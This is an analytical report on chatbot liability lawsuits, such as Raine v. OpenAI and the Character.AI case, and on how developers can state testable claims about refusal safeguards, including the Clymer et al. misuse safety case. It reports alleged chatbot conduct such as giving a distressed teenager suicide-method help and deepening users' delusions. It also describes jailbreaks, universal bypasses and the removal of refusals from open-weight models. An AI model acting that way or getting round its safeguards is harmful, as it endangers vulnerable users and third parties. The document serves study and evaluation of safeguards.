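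It is also unclear whether every open-weight model is open-source software. The directive describes such software as having source code that is openly shared, and as software that people may freely use, modify and redistribute. Weights are not source code in the usual sense, and some licences restrict what people may do with them.

Even when the exemption applies, it protects only the person who supplied the model. A business that builds a free model into a commercial chatbot can be liable for the model's defects, so it has a reason to test the refusals itself.

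The directive covers only some of the harms that refusals are meant to prevent. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or personal data. They can't claim for a purely financial loss from a scam or for an invasion of privacy by itself. Someone whose photograph a chatbot sexualised would need to show medically recognised psychological harm or claim under a different law.

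### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service. Rinkerman (2026) reports in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, though at an early stage, before anyone had proved the facts.

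Under the directive, software is a product but information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not. A developer could argue that a harmful answer is information, like a paragraph in a chemistry book. A plaintiff could reply that the defect is in the program that failed to refuse. The directive's introductory text gives the plaintiff some support, because it would hold a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour. The plaintiff's argument is strongest when a vulnerable user reached the answer through ordinary conversation. It is weaker when a user removed the refusals himself, because the program then did what he had altered it to do.

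An American plaintiff can avoid part of this problem by suing for negligence, which concerns what the developer did and doesn't depend on calling the model's answer a product. The court would then weigh the burden of each precaution against the harm it would have prevented.

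## What have the chatbot lawsuits tested so far?

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot's refusal training was adequate. Judges have mostly dealt with preliminary questions, such as whether a chatbot can count as a product and which cases to hear together. But the court papers, especially in *Raine v. OpenAI*, contain detailed arguments about what a developer owes a vulnerable user.

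### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, and later amended their complaint. They have not yet had to prove their allegations at trial.

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers argue that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a defective design. They say an ordinary person would not expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then give him information about methods of suicide. They also say OpenAI had a safer design available, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and had once refused requests about self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm,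 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

The failure-to-warn claim alleges that OpenAI knew, but did not tell families, that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, that its safeguards weakened over long conversations, and that they were easy to get round. The lawyers argue that with proper warnings, Adam's parents could have monitored or prevented his use of ChatGPT.

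The negligence claims cover much of the same conduct. The family argues that a reasonable company would have tested the model for longer, checked users' ages and stopped conversations about suicide. It alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event.

The family's most distinctive allegation is that OpenAI loosened its rules on suicide before Adam died. The complaint gives this history:

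| Date | OpenAI's written rule, as the family describes it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 to May 2024 | Refuse requests for self-harm content |
| 8 May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not change or quit the conversation |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content. Take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm |

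The lawyers read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they reproduce covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The February 2025 version still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. So if ChatGPT gave Adam the help his parents describe, it broke the rule then in force.

This leaves two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, OpenAI chose a bad rule and the model followed it by keeping the conversation going, so a jury would judge the company's policy. In the second, the model failed to follow a rule that should have protected him, so a jury would judge the company's training and testing.

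The family uses both accounts, although there is some tension between them. OpenAI says that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, which the family's lawyers call a distraction from its decision to remove the refusal rule. But they also rely on that weakening in their claims about design and warnings. They point out that in OpenAI's tests on self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% with single prompts but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. They infer that OpenAI had tested the model's safety almost entirely with single prompts before launch.

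The timing of the last rule change is weaker evidence. According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. A change in the model might have led him to chat more, but he might also have done so because his distress was getting worse.

The old refusal rule isn't necessarily the best alternative either, because a bare refusal can be the wrong response to a person in crisis. In the September 2025 letter that the family cites, clinicians instead recommended that the chatbot explain that it is not human and direct the person to someone they trust or a crisis line.

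### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his cries for help. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

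OpenAI's other main argument is misuse. The company said that Adam Raine should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). OpenAI also said that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes a passage of the company's answer that lists "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes of the death.

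The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The figure of 100 doesn't show that ChatGPT refused dangerous requests, because a single reply can give the number of a crisis line and then answer the dangerous question. To judge whether the safeguards worked, a jury would need to know what else those replies contained and what ChatGPT wrote in its other replies. The figure may even help the family, since a system that responded to signs of danger more than 100 times had detected some of them.

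It is still relevant to OpenAI's defence. It suggests that the model's safety training had not simply stopped working, and it weakens any claim that nobody told Adam where to find help. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI should have warned his parents, who did not see the replies.

IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that OpenAI also relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a social network from many claims over its users' posts. The law fits a chatbot less well because the developer's own model writes the replies, though OpenAI could argue that the user's prompts and other people's writings shaped them.

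Much of the evidence is in transcripts that the public has not seen in full. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had filed the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. Each side has an interest in choosing the passages that favour it, so neither the complaint nor the count of 100 can replace the whole record.

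### Was he an ordinary user or someone defeating a safeguard?

The two sides' accounts of the same conversations raise different legal questions. If Adam was an ordinary user, a jury would ask whether ChatGPT's default behaviour was safe enough for a distressed teenager. If he was defeating a safeguard, the jury would also have to ask whether OpenAI should have expected this and how much more it should have done to prevent it.

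OpenAI says he disguised why he was asking, but even on its account he needed only an ordinary subscription to reach the model. In computer security, the person who gets round a protection is usually the opponent, but here he was the person it was supposed to keep safe.

That makes the child-resistant lighter a better comparison than the Windows kernel. If a child manages to light one, the maker can't dismiss it as misuse, though a single failure doesn't prove that the design was bad.

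California courts generally treat a user's misuse of a product as a complete defence only if the maker could not reasonably have expected it. Foreseeable misuse may still reduce the damages in proportion to the user's share of the fault.

OpenAI will probably find it hard to show that nobody could have foreseen a teenager disguising his reasons, because a company that forbids a use in its terms has presumably thought of it. The family also alleges that OpenAI had known for some time that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations. The terms are more useful to OpenAI as evidence that it told users about the limits, if Adam or his parents read them.

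The company has a better argument about what it could reasonably have done. A model can't verify a user's claim to be writing a story, and refusing everyone who makes that claim would turn away honest writers. But this argument is weaker when the model has months of other messages from the same person, many openly about suicide. A reasonable safeguard might then consider the whole history, as some developers now do when looking for misuse.

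The jury may not have to put Adam in one category for all seven months. He could have disguised his purpose in some messages and stated it plainly in others. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. If the transcripts show that ChatGPT gave harmful help in reply to an undisguised request, the misuse defence would not explain that reply. If ChatGPT consistently refused until he invented an innocent reason, OpenAI's case would be much stronger.

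If a jury found that ChatGPT was not a substantial factor in the death, OpenAI would win on causation, even if its safeguards had been poor.

### Can a chatbot be a product?

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

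In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's product claims go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas expressed in it. Futurism notes that technology companies generally prefer the law to treat what they make as a service.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's free speech protection covered the chatbot's output, but only for that stage of the case.

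At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law could then provide a remedy. Conway therefore made no finding that Character.AI was defective or had caused the death. Other courts can adopt her reasoning, but a California judge doesn't have to follow it.

Her distinction between the app and the ideas in it is hard to apply to refusals. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, while a cruel sentence in a reply looks more like expression. Refusal training is part of how the developer built the program, but it also determines which sentences the program writes. A plaintiff would describe a failed refusal as a broken safety device, and a developer would describe it as expression that the plaintiff disliked.

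The ruling also covered Google, which did not run the chatbot. Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent Garcia, says the judge found sufficient allegations that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew about the dangers. A company that supports someone else's chatbot might therefore face similar claims if a plaintiff can show that it knew enough about the dangers.

Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement does not establish who was right, and a jury will probably never decide whether Character.AI's safeguards were adequate for Setzer.

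### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families have sued OpenAI. One survivor filed a federal suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The plaintiffs had no relationship with OpenAI and had not agreed to any terms of use, so the company can't argue that they misused ChatGPT.

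In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the FSU shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A widow whose husband died in the shooting has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

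The suits involve two possible failures, which a court could treat differently. ChatGPT may have answered questions it should have refused, and OpenAI may have failed to recognise a threat and alert somebody. A better refusal would address only the first failure, and might not have prevented the attack if the gunman could find the same information elsewhere.

What OpenAI could have known depends on the messages. If each question was one that hunters, students or worried parents also ask, OpenAI can argue strongly that no single exchange gave it notice of a crime. If the questions together revealed a plan, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI should have noticed, because it had the whole conversation on its servers. The developer of an open-weight model never sees such a conversation, so it would have a much stronger claim to ignorance.

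A decision for OpenAI would not necessarily mean that its refusals were adequate. The judge could find that the company owed these victims no duty, or that the gunman's crime was the only legal cause of their injuries, without examining how the model behaved. Letting the case continue wouldn't establish that the refusals were inadequate either.

OpenAI faces similar questions in a federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The company asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because of a related one in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that he refused. His ruling settled only whether the two cases could run side by side. According to Courthouse News, he also accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law.

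### The later suits

Many later plaintiffs make allegations like the Raines'. One is a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). Another is a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

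McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 23-year-old allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide. Because he was an adult, OpenAI can't argue that he needed a parent's consent, but it may find it easier to argue that he was responsible for how he used the product.

Other suits are about medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a couple who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine that prevented her seizures. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blockage in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

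Refusal tests provide little evidence about such cases, because the user is asking in good faith and most people who ask about their health would be worse off if the model declined. The plaintiffs' best alternative design may be a model that answers cautiously and refers the person to a doctor when the stakes are high.

At least one further suit concerns violence against someone other than the user. It alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

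State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The main charge in these eight suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Some of the complaints point out that users can easily get round certain guardrails.

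These suits could test OpenAI's statements about its safeguards more directly than the safeguards themselves. A safeguard that works 95% of the time might meet the standard of reasonable care and still make a promise of complete protection misleading. A company that relies on a weak safeguard could also be negligent even if it describes the safeguard honestly.

### Where the cases stood in December 2026

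In *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of the California cases, including *Raine*, under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father and a bank suing in another case opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until the courts assigned a judge to run the joint proceeding.

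Coordination spares both sides from gathering the same evidence twelve times and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings. It also means one judge's view of Section 230, or of whether ChatGPT counts as a product, could affect every case. But the people in these cases used ChatGPT in very different circumstances. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the cases. Five of the eight concern deaths, at ages from 16 to 48, and only two involve minors.

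By August 2026 the proceeding had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, and Microsoft was a defendant alongside OpenAI. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, with a liaison and a six-member steering committee. Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco in October and expected those suits to join the group.

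As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a ruling in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether Section 230 protects OpenAI, or whether any of the complaints should be dismissed. There is also no sign of a trial date, verdict or settlement in *Raine*. No jury has weighed the defence that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT or the allegation that it should have refused him more firmly.

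## Which claims about preventing harm survive if refusals are removable?

Claims about how a model normally responds survive, and so do dated reports of how long a bypass took. Refusals alone can't support the claim that nobody can use a model for some harm, or that an open release is safe. To defend an open release, a developer needs evidence about what the model can do after someone has removed the refusals.

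### What makes a claim testable

The claim "our model is safe" is too vague to test unless the developer specifies the harm, the tier of attacker, the access that attacker has, the date the claim applies to and the evidence behind it.

Most of these details come from an AI Security Institute (AISI) study of fraud, which covered 14 models and three kinds of adversary: people without technical skill, technically skilled individuals and organised groups. The marking scheme, which law enforcement experts helped write, covered whether someone could use an answer directly in a fraud attempt and whether the answer was more helpful than a basic web search. A developer could use results like these to claim that its model gave unskilled fraudsters little more help than a search engine would, without implying anything about organised groups.

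If a developer reports a good result without specifying both the attacker and their access to the model, readers may apply it to people it doesn't cover. For example, a refusal rate for plain requests to a hosted model is useful to a parent whose child uses it, but almost irrelevant to someone worried about a criminal with a downloaded copy.

The date matters because new evidence can overturn a careful judgment within weeks. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. That rating covers the model's own behaviour, not misuse, but claims about safeguards need the same kind of revision.

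The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to start by stating what their safeguards must achieve. For example, a usage policy might forbid customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The corresponding requirement would be that the safeguards prevent customers from doing so, and it would state which attackers the developer has in mind and what the developer assumes. Meeting this requirement is much harder than writing the policy, because customers can break a rule that the developer has no means of enforcing.

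The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all of this is enough. The institute recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or review it. The institute's process doesn't cover protecting the weights from theft, so a developer could follow every step without showing anything about what an attacker with a copy could do.

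### Six claims

The table applies this test to six common claims. The figures in the suggested wordings are invented.

| Claim | Does it hold? | For whom? | What would make it false? | A more honest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines harmful requests by default | Yes, if tests of plain requests support it | Ordinary users and casual misusers (tiers 0 and 1) | Frequent harmful answers to a new set of plain requests | "In May, version 3 refused 970 of 1,000 plain harmful requests and 12 of 1,000 harmless ones." |
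| Ordinary users will not come upon dangerous help by accident | No, though "rarely" may hold | Ordinary users (tier 0) | A single case | "We found no dangerous help in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, so the rate is probably below 0.03%." |
| As of a given month, a bypass took experts a given number of hours | Yes, as a record of a test | Skilled attackers on a hosted model (tier 3) | An error in the test, such as a grader that missed earlier successes | "In May, two experts took nine hours to find a universal jailbreak. Anyone they gave it to could use it in minutes." |
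| Nobody can use the model for a given harm | Not because of refusals, but perhaps because the model lacks the ability | Fails most easily for people who can change the weights (tiers 4 and 5) | One successful use | "With the refusals removed, experts spent 400 hours on this task and got no usable help." |
| An open release is safe because the model refuses | No | Fails for holders of the weights (tier 5) | Cheap removal, which already exists | "The model refuses by default, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals." |
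| An open release adds little risk, because the developer tested an altered version and it adds little to what is already available | Sometimes | Holders of the weights (tier 5) | A better alteration, better tools or the wrong comparison | "In May, our altered version did no better on these tests than altered versions of three named public models." |

Removability hardly affects the claim about default behaviour, since ordinary users don't alter the model. The developer only has to specify which version it tested and whether the classifiers were on. It should also report wrongful refusals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) is a good example. It reports that in SecureBio's tests, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones.

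Accidents are harder to rule out because they are rare. If a developer checks n randomly chosen conversations and finds no dangerous help, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of finding nothing is (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5%. After ten thousand clean conversations, the developer can therefore set an upper limit of 0.03% on the rate, which would still allow 30,000 bad conversations a day on a service that has 100 million. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would have to check about three million conversations, including the long ones in which safeguards tend to weaken.

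The claim about expert hours is the most secure of the six because it describes something that happened. If somebody later finds a quicker bypass, the claim stays true but becomes a poor guide to what attackers need. A small test also tends to overestimate how long the public will take to find a bypass. Suppose a search takes 40 hours on average, and the chance of success is the same in every hour. The fastest of 100 people searching independently would need 24 minutes on average. Real searches take time to get started, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but a released model may have many thousands of people searching.

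The claim that nobody can use the model for a given harm covers every tier, so one person with an altered copy can disprove it. Keeping a hosted model's weights private isn't enough to support the claim, because AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025. The claim can hold only if the model lacks the ability to help cause the harm. To show that, the developer has to test the model without its refusals, and the refusals contribute nothing to the argument. Even then, "we found no way" is more accurate than "nobody can", because the testers may have missed something.

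Removable refusals do not make an open release safe, though it may well be safe for another reason, such as that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe the safeguards on open-weight models as "relatively easy to remove", and advise against relying on prevention alone once the weights are public. The contributors include employees of several leading developers, so this is hardly a fringe view.

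### From bypass time to an estimate of risk

None of these claims quantifies the harm a safeguard prevents. A developer can address that question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose hosted model could help a novice cause large-scale harm if the model had no safeguards.

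The developer wants to show that the model adds less expected harm than a set limit. The developer argues that the model could reach that limit only by helping novices along one known route, that its safeguards and procedures keep this risk below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks. A state programme or a team of experts would need a separate argument.

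#### Measuring the effort

Experts write a set of requests that such a novice would need answered. Paid testers then try to get answers past the safeguards. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. This produces a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests answered.

The testers should be more skilled than a typical novice, and may use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks bought on black markets. They shouldn't own shares in the developer, since they might then prefer to find nothing. Closing their accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer leaves them open and adds a time penalty each time it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

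#### Turning hours into harm

Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected damage per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage if one succeeds. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R once for a world without its model and once for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the uplift.

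Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing people down. Suppose a novice would send Q requests a day to an unprotected model, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The novice makes the same progress as before but reaches each point later, and may give up first.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each lasting 50 days, and a success causes $1 billion of damage. Each day of useful work adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of success without the model and 0.01 percentage points with it. The novice needs two answers a day.

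| Situation | Useful days out of 50 | Chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50 | 0.05% | $10 million | None |
| Unprotected model | 50 | 0.5% | $100 million | $90 million |
| One day to find a bypass that then works for every request | 49 | 0.49% | $98 million | $88 million |
| Half a day to get past the safeguards for each request | 25 | 0.25% | $50 million | $40 million |

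A one-off delay of a day prevents only 2% of the expected damage, because it takes one day from an attacker who plans to work for 50. A delay of half a day on every request prevents half of the damage. The number of hours needed to find the first bypass can therefore be a misleading measure of protection, since it matters more whether later requests are delayed too.

Bypassing a model's safeguards once may not be enough if the developer keeps repairing them. The imaginary developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks, so a novice who has found one may soon need another. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology in the Astra system card. It is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction".

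#### Which inputs are guesses?

The attack tests measure only E, the time needed to get past the safeguards. Experts use tests of the model's abilities to help them estimate the unprotected model's effect on the chance of success and the number of requests per day. They use their own judgment to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, people's patience and the chance of success without the model.

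An error in these estimates can make the dollar figures badly wrong, however careful the testing. If there were 200 attempts a year instead of 20, every dollar figure in the table would be ten times as large. But the safeguards in the last row would still halve the damage, because a and D multiply the protected and unprotected figures alike. A developer can therefore defend the claim that its safeguards halve the risk more easily than the claim that the risk is below $50 million a year.

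The claimed reduction still depends on how many answers the attacker needs. If a novice needed one answer every five days instead of two a day, a delay of half a day per request would leave about 45 useful days out of 50 and prevent only 9% of the damage. Clymer and colleagues accept that this kind of case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and a threatening message needs only one.

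They also admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious versions. For example, they treat attempts as independent, but attackers share jailbreaks. They assume a fixed number of attempts, although more people might try if help is easy to get. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally better than having no model. Its main value is probably that the developer has to write down its guesses, so other people can dispute them.

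#### After release

The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and allows itself a month to repair its safeguards or restrict access when the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly, but the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still had most of their work to do, so a month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could complete in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem.

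#### When someone can remove the safeguards

The argument depends on the safeguards staying in place. Clymer and colleagues support this assumption partly by judging that nobody outside the developer seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That is reasonable for a hosted model as long as its weights are secure, but false for an open-weight model from the day it is released. Removing the refusals takes effort only once, as in the row with a single day's delay, and people who download an altered copy avoid most of that effort.

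A developer that publishes weights therefore needs a different argument. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two. One is that the model can't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. The other is that the developer is helping society withstand the harm, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the formula, the first argument is that p_unprotected is already low, and the help in the second can lower the chance of success or the damage.

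Whether an open release adds little risk also depends on what the developer compares it with. Suppose that altered models already available would produce $90 million of expected damage a year in the example, and that the new model would raise this to $100 million. The release adds $10 million compared with existing models, but $90 million compared with a world without any such models. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift by comparison with conventional tools, which would give the larger figure. The smaller figure measures what this release changes, and the larger one measures how much danger open-weight models have created together. A developer that reports only the smaller figure should name the models it used for comparison.

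### How developers word their claims

OpenAI is fairly careful in the Astra system card, where it concedes that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It says it aims to make its safeguards so robust that "an attacker would need to spend considerable time and effort" to find one. This claim is close to the one about expert hours, and it still holds if refusals are removable because it concerns a hosted model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

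The word "considerable" is so vague that no result could clearly prove the claim wrong. AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, which is a lot for someone who is just curious but very little for a criminal group. The document that makes the claim also contains material for a better one. Four private testing organisations, with more information than ordinary customers get, found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it took measures against them. A claim that gave both results and the hours each team spent would be testable.

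OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". This claim is easier to check because it compares two named models. On one set of prompts about severe biological risks, Sol refused 10.3% and Astra refused 98.2%. But OpenAI built the prompts to defeat its earlier models, which put Sol at a disadvantage, so the gap probably exaggerates the improvement. Still, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data, so the gain isn't just memorisation.

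Before the release, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under its own framework. This was more a decision than a measurement. OpenAI keeps the full report behind it internal, partly because the details could help attackers, so outsiders can't check how the company concluded from its test results that the safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is less careful in its summary. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on Fable 5 "block its ability to perform tasks in high-risk domains", and gives biology and cybersecurity as examples. Read literally, this means that nobody can use the model for such tasks. The claim doesn't specify an attacker, a failure rate or a date. The bypass that Amazon researchers found in June 2026 made the claim false, even though Anthropic considered the bypass minor.

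Anthropic was more precise when it launched the model. It called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and warned that they would sometimes block harmless requests. "Robust enough" also expresses a decision, but it allows for degrees of robustness. An accurate summary could have said just as briefly that the safeguards detect most requests for dangerous help in these subjects and pass them to a less capable model.

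For open weights, the best example is still OpenAI's 2025 case for gpt-oss, which relied on worst-case testing rather than refusals. It specified the harms, the access, the date and the evidence.

Z.ai spent two weeks working on GLM-5.3's safeguards before it published the weights. That work can support a claim about how the unaltered model behaves for the businesses and hobbyists who use it as released, but not a claim that the release is safe against attackers, who can remove the safeguards with few resources.
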